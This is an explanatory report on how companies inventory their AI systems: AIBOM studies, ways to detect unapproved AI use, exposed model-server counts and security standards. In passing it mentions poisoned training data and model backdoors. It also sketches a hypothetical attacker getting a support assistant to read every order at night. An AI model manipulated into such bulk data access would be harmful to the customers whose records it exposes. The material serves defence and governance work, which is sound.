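Even a score of 54 overstates how much the AIBOMs record. The required fields hold details such as the format's name and the file's serial number, so those 20 points show only that the generator produced a valid file. The average model had a fifth of the fields in the model card category, which covers most of what a buyer would want to know. About 73% of the AIBOMs gave a licence and 39% named a dataset, but only 17% listed technical limitations and 10% included a safety assessment. Nearly all had a description, but Erfan and colleagues found only 211 descriptions that contained more than placeholder text.

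Some of the gaps probably come from the generator. The field for intended use was empty in all 97,940 files, more likely because the generator doesn't pick up the text than because nobody on Hugging Face has ever explained what a model is for. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limitations may affect which fields appear. But publishers clearly also differ in how much they document. Among models that linked to a research paper, 65% also named a dataset, compared with 35% of the rest, and the same generator processed both groups.

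These numbers undermine CISA's rule about absence. Suppose someone is found to have poisoned a popular training dataset by adding examples that make models misbehave. A company that searched these AIBOMs for the dataset's name would get no answer for about 61% of the models, and it could not conclude from this that those models were unaffected.

### Harmless parts that combine badly

A complete AIBOM might still not be enough. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee et al., 2025) describes three pilots at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. In the first, Smurf, the team designed a very thorough AIBOM with ten categories, from training data to ethics. In the second, they tried it on OPAL, the laboratory's own platform for language models, and filled it in for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many of the questions concerned facts that the publisher hadn't disclosed or that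 nobody could check. The team also concluded that a parts list has a more basic limitation, because it can show what a system contains "but not how those ingredients interact to create exploitable vulnerabilities."

Nathanson and colleagues present this as a lesson from practice, without measurements, but De Ceukelaire's phishing trick is a good example. Each chatbot feature it used would look ordinary on a list, and the weakness appeared only when somebody combined them.

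For the third pilot, AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), the team switched from describing models to testing them. AIRS has 41 fields, many of which hold the result of a check. Model files in the pickle format can run hidden code when opened, so one check blocks any file in an unsafe format. Another compares hashes to detect altered files. In a trial with an open-weight model, AIRS blocked an unsafe file and caught one in which the team had changed a single byte. A test for contaminated training data did less well. It scored 0.65 on a sample of only 30, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nathanson and colleagues recommend using such tests to decide what to examine further, not as a pass mark.

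AIRS examines only the model, not agents, tools or connectors, so it doesn't solve the problem found in the second pilot and would have passed De Ceukelaire's chatbot. The team chose this scope because model files are easier to check, and they admit that it understates the risk of the whole system.

They also compared their 41 fields with the two standard formats. SPDX 3.0 had good matches for a model's identity and test results, while CycloneDX 1.6 had few matches beyond basic identity. Many of the 41 fields cover specialised matters such as blocked files and tests for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), so having few matches doesn't mean CycloneDX can record little about AI. It has fields for plenty of other facts about AI, including many that are left empty on Hugging Face.

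### Entries that someone else can check

Most entries in an AIBOM are the publisher's own statements. Two projects try to make them checkable with hashes and digital signatures. A signature lets anyone confirm who issued a record and that nobody has changed it since.

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate signed record for every stage of a model's life. The training data, the training code, the weights and the finished system each get a record with a hash and links to the records of what they were made from. If someone swaps the weights file on a server, the new file's hash won't match the signed one. When a flaw is discovered in a component, such as a training library, an engineer can follow the links to every model trained with it.

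Safronov and colleagues compared their design, TAIBOM, with SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards on four tasks: declaring training data, detecting poisoned data, detecting tampering and tracing the effects of a known flaw. They judged TAIBOM better on all four, but they based this on its features and report no measurements of how many attacks it catches or how long it takes. They add that "trusted" doesn't mean "secure". A signature proves that a dataset hasn't changed since someone signed it, so data that an attacker poisoned beforehand will pass every check. They also haven't yet worked out how to withdraw signatures when a component turns out to be bad, or how to sign datasets too large to hash in full.

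*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, May 2026) brings a similar idea closer to practical use in trusted research environments, which are locked-down computer systems where researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records. It extends CycloneDX 1.5 with fields for a hash of the model, the source of its training data, the settings and hardware it ran with, and a hash of the results. The sample entry describes a cancer-risk model and includes the name of the registry dataset behind it, the type of graphics chip and a signature over the whole file. Software agents collect the information before, during and after each run.

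Radanliev and colleagues report that they used the recorded hashes to rebuild the software for an analysis in four separate environments with 98.7% fidelity. Their system also checked 6,520 software components for known flaws. In a benchmark against two existing scanners, 96.2% of the flaws it reported were correct, and it found 91.4% of those it should have found. The time an analyst needed for each check fell from 110 minutes to 41.

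These figures are harder to interpret for language models, because the main test used a much simpler cancer-prediction model and the flaws were in ordinary software libraries, which a good SBOM would also list. Radanliev and colleagues describe the evaluation as controlled and based on replaying workflows, but elsewhere mention sites in Britain's National Health Service, so it isn't clear how realistic the conditions were. Their system also caught every malformed file in a set of 25, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The validation script printed in the paper checks that each component has a hash, but would accept any string of characters as one. Detecting a swapped model would require the separate step of comparing the hash with the actual file.

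### Who can use it, and on what data

Even a signed and complete AIBOM would have been little use to the security manager on the Friday when supplier X lost its tokens. None of the 50 elements on the G7 list records who owns the assistant at the retailer, who uses it or which keys it holds. One element covers how data flows between the system's components and outside services, and another covers security controls, which can include access restrictions. But both would normally describe the product as its maker built it, so they wouldn't show that this retailer had given the assistant an account that could read every order.

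The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered including an element for how much the system can decide on its own but left it out, although its members thought it would help in judging how much damage a compromise could do. They noted that countries may cover this elsewhere, for instance in safety rules. For now, the retailer also has to record this itself.

A parts list is better than an inventory for finding which systems contain a flawed component. Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in the library that runs the complaint sorter. The retailer's inventory entry has the model's name and the server it runs on, but not the library, so searching the inventory for the library would find nothing. The AIBOM lists the library, so a search there would find a match in seconds. The manager then needs the inventory to see how urgent the repair is. The complaint sorter sits on an isolated server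 with one user, so the repair can probably wait until Monday.

Readers can match one record to the other only if both identify the model in the same way, ideally by its exact version and hash. The two records also need different authors. After the OPAL pilot, Nathanson and colleagues recommended separate sets of questions for developers, who control the training data, and for the organisations that deploy the model, which control the servers and updates. The retailer can write its own record without help because it granted all the permissions listed there. It has to ask the supplier about the parts inside a rented model or a bought product, and the supplier may not know or may not want to tell.

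## How undeclared AI systems are found

The furniture retailer's security manager can list only the systems that somebody has mentioned. To find the others, the manager has to look for traces of AI use in records the company already keeps, such as network logs and invoices. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), an account of IBM's latest study of data breaches, points out that a memo about acceptable use won't reveal an analyst who pastes customer records into a chatbot. Searching the right records might, but no kind of record is complete.

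### Where to look

When a laptop opens a website, it first looks up the site's address on a domain-name server, and the company can log these lookups. A manager can then compare the log with a list of domains that belong to AI services. Each match shows the service, the device and the time, but not what the employee typed or which account they used. If an approved support assistant contacts its developer's servers all day, the manager has to separate that traffic from other traffic to the same servers. A new service that isn't on the list produces no match, and an employee working from home may bypass the log.

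Sign-in records cover staff who log in to outside services with their work accounts. The same system usually keeps a list of access grants, the permissions employees have given outside apps to read their mail or files. The list shows the app, the employee and what the app can read, which fills several fields of an inventory entry. Vercel could have found the AI office suite this way, because an employee had connected it to a work account. A chatbot that someone uses through a personal account appears in neither record, and this gap is probably large. In a Telus Digital survey cited in Communications of the ACM's *The Real Significant Threat of Shadow AI*, 68% of enterprise employees said they used public AI assistants through personal accounts.

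A script can retrieve a list of every server, model and key in a cloud account from the provider. This works reliably for accounts the company knows about, but it misses any account that a developer opened with a personal credit card. Ready-made inventory products have a similar limit. Microsoft's dashboard displays assets that have already been discovered and takes its agent details from a Microsoft registry. An agent missing from that registry presumably won't appear, even though Microsoft promises that the dashboard shows the "full population of AI assets".

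Device scans can find a model that sends nothing over the network. Software on each company laptop lists the installed programs, running processes, large model files and browser extensions. It might find Ollama, a popular free tool for running downloaded models. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a new installation accepts connections only from its own computer, so other machines can't detect it. The scan should also report each extension's permissions, since an extension that can read every web page can read the customer records in an open tab. Device scans miss computers that the company doesn't manage, and may miss chatbots that people use as ordinary web pages.

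A code search checks the company's code for the addresses of model developers' APIs, the libraries that call them and strings that look like API keys. It identifies the project and the person who wrote the line, but not whether the program ever ran. It also misses anything that staff build elsewhere. For example, an employee who makes an app by describing it to a chatbot may never store any code where the company would search. In November 2026, researchers found 35,578 apps built with the chatbot Grok that anyone could open without signing in, and some exposed internal data from more than 30 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026).

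Automated searches also raise false alarms. In *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a security scan of 14,353 servers that offer tools to agents flagged serious problems in 11.1% of them, but correcting for false alarms lowered the estimate to about 7.6%. Someone at the retailer would have to check each hit before adding it to the inventory.

Invoices, card statements and expense claims show who pays for AI and how much. They can reveal a £20 subscription that an employee uses only at home, but not free tools, downloaded models or features bundled into other software. Staff surveys can cover all of these, as well as people's reasons for using them, but their accuracy depends on staff remembering what they use, answering honestly and knowing which products contain AI.

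### Bundled features, phones and short-lived agents

Using the summarise button in a retailer's helpdesk program leaves no new trace in the retailer's network log, because the software supplier's server sends the complaints to a model developer. DigitalXRAID, a security company, warns that AI features in help desks, customer databases and productivity tools create the same exposure as public chatbots.

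To find AI features in a supplier's program, the manager has to read the supplier's release notes and check the program's settings. Many suppliers also publish a list of the other companies that handle their customers' data, and a model developer's name on it is a good clue that the program uses AI. The next contract could require the supplier to give notice before turning on an AI feature.

AI use on personal phones is even harder to detect. Communications of the ACM describes how a developer whose employer offers no suitable tool may look up an unapproved chatbot on a phone. If the phone uses a mobile network and the developer types the question from memory, the company has no record of it. The company can ask staff about such use, and can limit the damage by controlling which devices can open customer records.

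An agent can also be created and removed between scans. If the manager scans once a month and an agent exists for three days, the scan has about a 10% chance of catching it. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found signs of rapid turnover among tool servers on the public internet. Of 464 servers that responded on 21 July 2026, 193 were gone three days later. Padilla attributes this to developers putting servers up and taking them down quickly. But the number of confirmed servers had jumped from 140 to 464 in the three days before 21 July, so some of the change may have come from the scans themselves.

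The central key services that Dalmet recommends are more useful here than frequent scans, because their logs remain after an agent is gone.

Inventory entries for longer-lived systems also go out of date, because a server's contents can change while its name stays the same. *Same Name, Different Server* calls this silent drift. Each entry should therefore record when and how someone last confirmed it. If the date is old, the manager should check the system again rather than delete the entry.

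### Estimating what is still missing

The hotel chain is much bigger than the retailer. Suppose it finds 120 AI systems in its network logs and 80 in its access grants, with 48 in both. The chain knows of 120 + 80 − 48 = 152 systems. It can estimate how many are in neither with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

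The 80 systems from the access grants are the second catch. The network logs had already found 48 of them, or 60%. If the logs also found 60% of all the chain's AI systems, then 120 is 60% of the total, so the total is 200. The general formula is

N = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of systems on both, and N is the estimated total. Since the chain knows of 152 systems, about 48 are missing. (It is a coincidence that this equals the overlap.) Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from roughly 170 to 225, which would leave between about 20 and 75 systems to find.

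The assumptions are hard to meet. The same systems must exist during both searches, every item on the lists must be a real AI system, and the team must match the lists correctly. If one list has "Cursor" and the other has "Composer 2" for the same tool, and the team misses the match, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too large.

The method also assumes that a system on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This will often be false, because a popular web tool leaves traces in many places and an obscure one leaves few. Suppose the chain really has 250 systems:

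| | Actual number | In network logs | In access grants | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular tools | 100 | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Obscure tools | 150 | 40 | 30 | 8 |
| All | 250 | 120 | 80 | 48 |

The list lengths and the overlap are the same as before, so the formula still gives 200, which is 50 too low. The logs catch 80% of the popular tools but only 27% of the obscure ones. Because popular tools are overrepresented in the access grants, checking the logs against them makes the logs look more thorough than they are. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the right answers, 100 and 150, but the team would need to know each tool's group.

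Grouping doesn't help with systems that neither method can reach. If staff also use 50 chatbots only on their phones, the figures from the two searches stay the same. The estimate can also be too high. If the logs cover only the office and most access grants come from people working at home, the two searches will have few systems in common, which inflates the estimate. In most companies, the systems that both searches miss are probably the bigger problem, so it is safer to treat 200 as a minimum.

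Padilla's last two scans show that the formula can greatly underestimate the total. They found 464 and 296 servers, with 271 in both, which gives an estimate of about 507. Yet Padilla had confirmed 640 different servers over the four scans that month, and cites an estimate by the scanning company Censys of more than 21,000 in May. Some of the 640 had probably closed before the last two scans, but that can't explain a fortyfold difference from the Censys figure. Both scans used the same software and the same eleven sources, so they would tend to find the same servers and miss the same ones.

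### Counting model servers from outside

A company can also look for its AI systems from the internet, as an attacker would. A scanner contacts one address after another and checks whether the reply looks like a known program. Ollama is a common target because its interface has no login. Changing one setting exposes it to the internet, and then anyone can list its models and use them.

Counts of exposed Ollama servers vary widely. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) queried FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) used the company's own scan from one day, while SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* combined 293 days of scans. Cornelißen's article gives the most recent count, by the security company Rapid7.

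| Source | Date | Exposed Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | 155,423 |
| Censys | September 2025 | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
| SentinelLABS | Over 293 days | 175,108 |
| Cornelißen, citing Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

The SentinelLABS total includes every server seen at least once, and 36% of them were seen only once. A core of about 23,000 servers produced most of the observations, which is close to the number Censys found in a day. Some of that core may be honeypots, which are decoys that security researchers set up to study attackers and that tend to stay online. Censys suspected honeypots when it found that over 70% of the Amazon machines offering Ollama also offered at least 48 other services. It removed every machine with more than 45 services, which halved its total. It then sent two short questions to the models on the remaining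 servers, and only 1,500 servers answered, though some of the others may just have been slow.

The number of search-engine entries can differ greatly from the number of machines. Across all the programs they studied, Hou and colleagues found 6,206 entries under one web domain that led to just two addresses. Their Ollama query also specified the program's usual port (the numbered channel it listens on), but Censys found more than a quarter of Ollama servers on other ports. Scans can cover only a small part of IPv6, the newer and vastly larger set of internet addresses. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) confirmed one exposed Ollama server among the routers and similar devices it examined, but warns against concluding that there are few elsewhere.

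Measuring a trend requires repeated counts by the same scanner, so the table can't show whether exposure has fallen since 2025. Censys counted 164,088 servers exposing AI-related software in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63%, according to *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026). The largest group, 113,926 servers, ran n8n, an automation program that stores the credentials for everything it connects to.

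Censys notes that an exposed server isn't necessarily vulnerable or compromised, but Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 (55%) of the 7,675 Ollama servers it studied. On 1,817 servers, for instance, the list of models included some loaded from a bare IP address.

None of these studies counts undeclared systems, because some exposed servers may be in their owners' inventories and some servers the scans can't see may be missing from them. The retailer should still scan its own addresses, which takes little effort, because a stranger who finds its server may not know whom to warn. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the servers it saw. A scan from outside wouldn't find the complaint sorter, because it runs on an isolated server.

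### What the surveys measure

Outside scans can't detect an employee using a chatbot in a browser, so figures for that usually come from surveys. The most quoted British figure is that 71% of employees have used unapproved AI tools at work. It comes from Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, for which the polling company Censuswide questioned 2,003 UK employees in October 2025. Workplace Insight's *Most people now use unapproved AI tools despite security and privacy risks* describes the 71% as those who had "used or tried" such tools, so a single experiment would count. Microsoft also reports that 51% use them weekly, but doesn't make clear whether that means 51% of all employees or 51% of the 71%, which would be 36% of employees. Microsoft sells AI tools to employers, and its announcement recommends buying such tools.

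Other surveys of unapproved AI use report figures from 27% to over 80%. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports the 27% figure, which is for government professionals. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* cites a Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 US employees, in which 59% of employees overall and 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved tools. TechRadar's *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily* cites figures from the security company UpGuard of over 80% for workers in general and nearly 90% for security professionals.

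Different samples and questions could explain much of this range. People whose employer has no AI policy may also disagree about whether their tool is unapproved. Surveys like these count people rather than systems, so if 71% of the retailer's 600 staff (426 people) had used the same chatbot, their use might account for only one new inventory entry.

IBM (2026) sponsored and analysed a Ponemon Institute study of 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026, drawing on 3,558 interviews. Incidents involving shadow AI, which ComplexDiscovery defines as staff running AI tools the organisation never approved, rose to 43%, from 20% a year earlier. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. ComplexDiscovery doesn't give the interview question. It describes the 43% as a share of the sample, while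 Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes it as a share of security incidents.

These figures can't show that shadow AI makes a breach more likely, because every organisation in the study had a breach. If unapproved AI is as common as the employee surveys suggest, most companies that weren't breached probably have it too. The difference in cost could also have other explanations. A large company has more staff to try unapproved tools and more records to lose. A company that investigates a breach thoroughly is more likely to discover shadow AI, and spends more on the investigation. The study can't rule out explanations like these because, as ComplexDiscovery notes, it looks at each cost factor separately.

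The rise from 20% to 43% is also hard to interpret, because Ponemon chose the organisations by judgement rather than at random and studied a different set each year. But more searching doesn't seem to explain the rise, since the share of organisations that regularly audited for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%.

Some of IBM's claims also change as people repeat them. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) associated a high level of shadow AI with $670,000 in extra breach costs. DigitalXRAID presents the $670,000 as how much more a shadow AI breach costs than a standard one. But breaches involving shadow AI averaged $4.63 million that year, only $190,000 more than the average for all breaches.

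### Watching staff or asking them

A company could find out much more by reading what its employees type. SC Media UK's *Shadow AI use creates security gaps, requiring technical enforcement* describes business browsers that can track and block individual prompts. For an inventory, the manager only has to know which tool someone uses, for what work and with what company data, but prompts might also include questions about an illness or a quarrel with a boss. In Britain and the EU, employers need a legal basis for monitoring and generally have to tell staff about it. A reasonable compromise would be to log domains instead of prompts, delete the logs after a set period and leave personal phones alone. The manager would then depend on staff to say what they use on those phones.

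Staff may not disclose the AI tools they use if they expect to be punished. The NCSC's September 2026 guidance on shadow AI, quoted in ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know*, shares Arko-Adjei's view that staff turn to unapproved tools when the official rules don't meet their needs. The NCSC's *Shadow IT*, which covers unapproved technology in general, finds that malicious intent is rare. *Spotlight on shadow IT* (Simon B, 2023) says staff should be able to speak openly about problems, including policies that stop them working effectively.

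This advice is plausible, but it isn't based on a comparison of companies that punish disclosure with companies that don't. Microsoft's survey partly supports it, since 28% of respondents said their company provided no approved tool. But 41% said they used unapproved tools because they were used to them in their personal lives, and an approved alternative may not change that habit. Punishment would also be awkward to administer if Cybernews and UpGuard are roughly right about executives and security professionals.

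The retailer could instead announce a month when anyone can declare a tool without penalty and keep using it while the manager reviews it, as long as they don't use it with customer data. If this works, staff should declare a larger share of the tools that appear in the network logs. A ban is harder to judge from the logs alone, because traffic to chatbots will fall whether people stop using them or switch to their phones. An anonymous survey before and after the ban would help show which happened.

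## What the existing standards and checklists require

Once the furniture retailer's staff have declared their tools, the security manager has a longer list but can't tell whether it would satisfy anyone else. The hotel chain that wants 2,000 beds could ask the retailer to follow any of about a dozen published texts. They all deal with inventories in some way, but they differ in how precisely they define an inventory and in who, if anyone, checks it.

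### The main texts

Three of the standards and checklists come from NIST. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary framework for organisations of every size and sector, and it covers harms such as unfair decisions as well as security. GOVERN 1.6 calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, resourced according to the organisation's risk priorities. NIST is revising the framework, partly because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. GOVERN 1.6 doesn't mention any of those subjects, so it will probably stay in the framework.

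NIST's other two texts are unfinished. The Cyber AI Profile is a draft supplement that applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The second text is a set of overlays for SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system, for instance by adding controls or explaining how an existing control applies to a language model.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly publish ISO/IEC 27001, which sets out how to run an information security programme. One control in its annex is an inventory of information and associated assets, including their owners. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a similar standard for AI, and companies can be certified to either. ISO/IEC 27090, which was still a draft in 2025, covers security threats to AI systems, but it is guidance, so companies cannot be certified to it.

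The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025 and took it to ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that spring and then into a full European standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. Both ETSI documents have 13 principles. The fifth requires developers, operators and whoever controls the data to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including the connections between them. The retailer needed a record of those connections on the Friday when supplier X lost its tokens.

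The inventory items in OWASP's 2024 checklist cover AI services, tools, owners and the sensitivity of data sources. OWASP has since issued more specialised guides, including second editions of those on agents and data security in autumn 2026. *General controls*, a page in OWASP's online guide, the AI Exchange, treats an inventory of current AI use and AI ideas as the bare minimum first step and suggests surveying staff to compile it. Asking about ideas is sensible because the security manager then hears of a tool before anyone connects it to customer data.

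The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry group, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix has 243 control objectives in 18 areas, most of which come from the CSA's older matrix for cloud computing. The CIS Controls have long put devices and software first.

| Issuer | Text | Status in late 2026 | Inventory clause | Can it be tested? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | AI Risk Management Framework | 2023 version in use, revision under way | GOVERN 1.6: mechanisms to inventory AI systems | Partly: a list exists or it doesn't, but NIST sets no level of completeness | The organisation itself |
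| NIST | Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft; comments under review | Software, suppliers' services, data and data flows | Partly: no method or frequency | The organisation itself |
| NIST | SP 800-53 overlays for AI | Outline of one overlay | CM-08 in the main catalogue: the components of each system | Yes, once someone fills in the blanks | Assessors for US federal systems; otherwise the organisation |
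| ISO and IEC | 27001 | 2022 edition in use | Information and associated assets, with owners | Partly: auditors sample it | Certification body |
| ISO and IEC | 42001 | Published 2023 | Resources behind each AI system | Partly: auditors test the process | Certification body |
| ISO and IEC | 27090 | Draft in 2025 | No requirement, only guidance | No | Nobody |
| ETSI | EN 304 223 | European standard since the turn of 2026 | Comprehensive inventory of assets and connections | Partly: no definition of "comprehensive" | The organisation or its customer |
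| UK government | AI cyber security code | Voluntary, January 2025 | Same as ETSI's | Same as ETSI's | The organisation or its customer |
| OWASP | Governance checklist v1.1 | May 2024, newer guides beside it | AI services, tools, owners and data sources | Yes or no boxes, with no evidence required | The organisation itself |
| OWASP | AI Exchange | Online guide, regularly updated | Current AI use and AI ideas | Partly | The organisation itself |
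| CSA | AI Controls Matrix | First published July 2025 | Catalogue of assets; inventory of sensitive data | Mostly | The organisation or an outside assessor |
| CIS | CIS Controls v8.1 | 2024, with AI guides from April 2026 | Devices and software, reviewed at least twice a year | Yes | The organisation itself |

The CIS controls are the most precise, specifying how often to review the inventory and which fields to record, but a company can follow them for years without an outside check. ISO/IEC 42001 is among the most closely checked standards, but its wording is less precise, so the outside auditor has to judge whether the company has documented its resources suitably.

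### One requirement in three forms

Suppose the analyst never declared the complaint sorter, so it runs on a company server without an inventory entry. Whether the retailer has broken a requirement depends on whether that requirement describes an outcome, a management process or a testable control.

GOVERN 1.6 describes an outcome. The playbook that goes with it is more detailed, and one of its pages, NIST's *Govern*, suggests that an inventory could hold documentation, links to source code, plans for handling incidents and the names of the people responsible. With a good one, NIST thinks, a company can quickly answer questions such as when someone last refreshed a model or how many users the company's models affect. (A security manager would first ask what the model can reach, which isn't among the examples.)

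NIST recommends policies that say who maintains the inventory, which systems go in it and which facts to record. It prefers an inventory of every system, since a partial one may be less valuable, but it accepts high-risk systems as the minimum. The complaint sorter is low-risk, so the retailer can leave it out on purpose and still meet GOVERN 1.6, but the inventory would look the same if the retailer had left it out by accident. NIST also calls the playbook "neither a checklist nor set of steps", and organisations may use as much or as little of it as they like.

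ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management process. The retailer's directors have to set a policy and assign responsibilities. Staff then assess the risks, document the resources each AI system uses, audit their own work and correct what they find. An outside auditor asks to see records of all this. Leaving the complaint sorter off the list wouldn't necessarily be a failure, provided the retailer has a reasonable way of finding missing models and adds this one when it is found. A company with a working process will still have a decent list in three years, but a company can also hold all the meetings and sign all the records while keeping a poor list.

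OWASP's reviewers think ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers the governance of an AI programme, but point out that it leaves out engineering matters such as tracking model versions and the origins of data. They recommend ISO/IEC 5338 for those.

One safeguard in CIS Control 2 is testable. It requires a company to remove unauthorised software or record an exception for it, and to check at least monthly. In May, a tester can list the programs on the server, find the one that runs the complaint sorter, see that the analyst installed it in March, and ask for the recorded exception. If there isn't one, the retailer has not met the safeguard, and a second tester would reach the same conclusion.

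That test works only for software on company machines. GOVERN 1.6 is vague, but it clearly also covers the rented support assistant and the summarising button. CIS's AI guides narrow this gap in coverage, but the safeguard's easily tested wording still concerns installed software.

The retailer could combine the two into its own control, requiring every AI system that can read customer records to have an inventory entry, with an owner and a list of permissions, within 30 days of first use. A tester could check whether the retailer passes or fails by taking ten systems from the network logs and access grants and looking up each one in the inventory.

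SP 800-53 already allows something similar. Its inventory control, CM-08, has blanks for what to record about each component and how often to review the inventory. NIST explains that an overlay can fill in blanks like these, so an AI overlay could require organizations to record the model version, tools and permissions, and to review the inventory monthly.

### The priorities in NIST's draft

Of these texts, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to setting out what a security manager should do first. It goes through all 106 outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework and adds notes about AI. Each outcome is rated priority 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational) for each of three aims: securing an organisation's own AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Megas and colleagues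 stress that "foundational" doesn't mean low, and that the numbers don't reflect how difficult an outcome is to achieve.

For securing AI systems, which is the retailer's problem, the entries on asset management look like this:

| Outcome | Priority | What the draft adds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of hardware | 3 | Nothing |
| Inventory of software, services and systems | 2 | Nothing, though built-in AI can be hard to identify |
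| Map of network traffic and data flows | 1 | Sort traffic into four groups |
| Inventory of suppliers' services | 2 | Nothing |
| Ranking of assets by importance | 2 | New classifications for AI systems |
| Inventory of data | 1 | Record origins, terms of use and changes |
| Management of assets throughout their life | 1 | Watch the quality of data |

For the software inventory, Megas and colleagues write that "standard cybersecurity practices apply", meaning that an organisation's existing security programme is enough. Yet they make it priority 2 because AI inside other products, especially third-party products, is not always easy to identify. It is hard to see how both can be true, since an ordinary software inventory wouldn't show the retailer's summarising button.

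The advice in the draft by Megas and colleagues to list models, APIs, keys and agents with their permissions would help, but it appears in a different column, under the use of AI for defence. Read literally, it applies to a chatbot that sorts security alerts but not to one that pays refunds. This is probably an accident of several people writing a large table, and the retailer should follow the advice for both chatbots.

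The priority numbers measure importance as well as novelty, since Megas and colleagues give priority 1 to managing the risks from suppliers, where they say the methods remain largely the same with or without AI. AI also changes little about listing software, so that alone doesn't explain why software got a lower priority. Megas and colleagues concede in the draft that assigning the numbers is subjective.

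The reasons for putting data first are clearer. Data often comes with conditions, such as a licence or the consent of the people it describes, and these still apply when someone uses it for a new purpose. The retailer's customers wrote their complaints to get a sofa repaired, so somebody should check what they agreed to before the analyst trains a model on the complaints. Data from outside adds uncertainty because the retailer didn't see how it was collected.

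An AI data inventory also needs facts that an ordinary one leaves out. A training script might load the complaints file and then discard every complaint under ten words, without changing the file on disk. Anyone who later examined the file would see complaints that the model wasn't trained on. Megas and colleagues therefore want a record of such changes. The record helps with security too, since an unrecorded change could be a sign that someone has poisoned the data.

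### Four kinds of network traffic

For data flows, the draft proposes sorting network traffic into four groups. At the retailer they might look like this:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Internal, from people | An employee opens a customer's order |
| Internal, from ordinary programs | A scheduled job copies all orders to a backup at 2 a.m. |
| Internal, from AI | The support assistant looks up an order |
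| External | A customer loads the website |

The first three all read the same order database, but normal activity for one would be alarming for another. The backup job reads every order every night. If an attacker gets the assistant to read every order at 2 a.m., that could easily be mistaken for the backup unless the retailer tracks the two separately. Separate tracking also lets the manager set an alert for the assistant alone, perhaps at 200 orders an hour.

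The entry doesn't explain how to tell the groups apart. The simplest way is to give every AI system its own account, as the retailer did with key 4, and sort by account. This fails when an employee installs an agent that works through the browser, because the agent uses the employee's login and its requests look like the employee's own. Megas and colleagues acknowledge that people and bots are hard to tell apart in external traffic, but this is also true inside the company. In practice, the AI group will contain the systems the retailer already knows about, plus any that behave strangely enough for someone to investigate.

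They also describe monitoring traffic to model registries and dataset sources as useful, mainly for catching attempts to introduce a malicious file. The retailer would also benefit because this traffic would have included the analyst's original download.

The draft puts data and data flows ahead of software, which seems right for a company whose main worry is an agent with too much access. In cases like Salesloft Drift, customers needed to know what a familiar tool could read. A company can start mapping data flows before it knows about every system, because network logs also show traffic from unlisted systems, and the map can then help build the inventory. The order is less suited to cases like Log4Shell, where a map of data flows would have been a slow way to find the flawed component. A company that runs dozens of downloaded models should probably move software up.

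### Fourteen hundred comments later

NIST held a workshop on the draft midway through the comment period, which ran from 16 December 2025 to 30 January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists consistent terms for AI and the profile's stability over time among the themes. Some of the more than 1,400 comments said the priorities were unclear. People asked for different names, better definitions, a fourth level, or an explanation of how NIST had arrived at the numbers.

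In April 2026 NIST set out four options for its priorities. It could keep three levels with clearer definitions, add a fourth level for tasks to do first, replace the priorities with a scale showing how much AI changes each task, or drop them altogether. NIST prefers the last option.

NIST gives several reasons. A hospital and a shop have different priorities, and a task that is urgent today may be routine in two years. An organisation that uses two profiles with conflicting rankings would have to reconcile them, and two companies in the same industry might do this differently. NIST also worries that a security team may struggle to get money for something it badly needs if the profile gives it the lowest priority. This concern would be greater if Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) is right that regulators and plaintiffs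 could come to use the profile as a benchmark.

These are fair points, but the small company loses most from the change. A bank has staff who can rank the 106 outcomes themselves, while the retailer has only one security manager, who could have started with the outcomes marked 1. Showing how much AI changes each task looks like the better compromise because it depends less on the sector. For example, listing the AI features in purchased software is about as awkward for a hospital as for a shop.

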